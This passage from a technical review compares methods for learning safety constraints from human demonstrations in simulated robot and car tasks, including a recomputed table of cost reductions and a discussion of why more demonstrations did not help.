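The maximum-entropy method ranked roughly in the middle in the first benchmark, but here SafeQIL had a lower cost than both configurations of the method on every task. On PointGoal1 with the original settings, the learned constraint had practically no effect, since an unconstrained PPO agent with the same settings earned a reward of 23.6 at a cost of 61. The maximum-entropy network also came last of three methods in Shah and colleagues' May 2026 comparison, though that comparison used only a 5×5 grid.

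No method is clearly the best yet. The variational method had the lowest cost on three of the four tasks. On PointCircle2, its reward was slightly higher than the human demonstrator's, at a cost of only 5. But its rewards of −14 and −9 on the two car tasks suggest that it stayed safe there largely by failing at the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that SafeQIL offers the most reliable balance between reward and cost. This seems fair for PointGoal1, but on CarPush2 the imitation baseline scores better on their own measure of that balance.

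Their comparison also somewhat disadvantages the maximum-entropy method. They measure every method's improvement against an unconstrained agent trained with soft actor-critic, the algorithm on which SafeQIL is built. The maximum-entropy method uses PPO, which had a higher cost than soft actor-critic on most tasks when neither was constrained. The next table uses their results to compare each method with an unconstrained agent that has the same optimiser and settings.

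| Task | Fall in cost with SafeQIL | Fall with maximum entropy, original settings | Fall with maximum entropy, borrowed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 30% | −3% | 25% |
| PointCircle2 | 93% | 29% | 92% |
| CarButton1 | 77% | 52% | 66% |
| CarPush2 | 77% | 36% | 25% |

With the borrowed settings, SafeQIL still leads on all four tasks, but its lead nearly disappears on PointCircle2 and is small on PointGoal1. Some of its advantage in the original comparison therefore came from the optimiser.

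The CarPush2 results show little about safety because none of the agents learned to push the object well. The human demonstrator earned a reward of 7.5, while the best unconstrained agent earned only 1.5. The agents' costs therefore don't show what a competent agent would do under the same constraint.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned each method's regularisation separately for each task, looking for the best balance between the reward and the true cost. Someone who needs to infer a constraint can't measure the true cost, so they would have to choose these settings some other way. The results are therefore closer to the best each method can do than to what a user should expect.

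### When more demonstrations don't help

Under the likelihood model, more demonstrations should rule out more false constraints, and they did on Scobee and Sastry's grid. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of their tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations instead of 40, and most methods performed worse. The maximum-entropy method showed no steady improvement. With the original settings, its cost on PointGoal1 stayed between 60 and 67. With the borrowed settings, its cost on CarPush2 rose from 179 to 203 and then 228, before falling to 186.

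They suggest that the person's approach to the tasks drifted over several days of recording, so the larger datasets contain different actions in nearly identical situations. This may well confuse the networks, but it shouldn't harm the likelihood itself, because a maximum-entropy expert is supposed to vary its route, and a second safe route only shows that more places are permitted. If drift is the cause, the problem probably lies in how the networks and policies train. The pattern is also noisy: with 320 demonstrations and the borrowed settings, the average cost on PointGoal1 was 46, with a standard deviation of 60 across three seeds.

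### Evidence from people outside the simulator

The keyboard demonstrations came from a person, but the robots, hazards and rules were all simulated. The highway tasks use real traffic as background, but their demonstrations come from trained agents. Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers walking around an obstacle and Stocking and colleagues' test with a driver steering a model car are closer to real use, but in both cases the researchers had placed the obstacle themselves and knew the correct constraint. Liu and colleagues describe autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics as potential applications, which is accurate given these tests.

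Nobody knows the true rule behind ordinary recordings of people, so a violation rate can't be calculated. One alternative is to infer C from some of the recordings and check whether it makes the rest more probable. Ziebart and colleagues tested their taxi model on trips left out of the training data, and the same approach could work for constraints.

Suppose a learned constraint forbids a place, eliminating 20% of the probability, and the observer allows for violations on 1% of trips. If the constraint is real and 100 new trips all respect it, their log-likelihood rises by 22 nats. If the place is open and people use it as often as the model predicts, about 20 of the new trips will pass through it, and the log-likelihood falls by 74 nats. A model that forbids everything the expert did not do would fail this test badly. But the test wouldn't reveal a preference that everyone shares, such as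 a liking for the river view.
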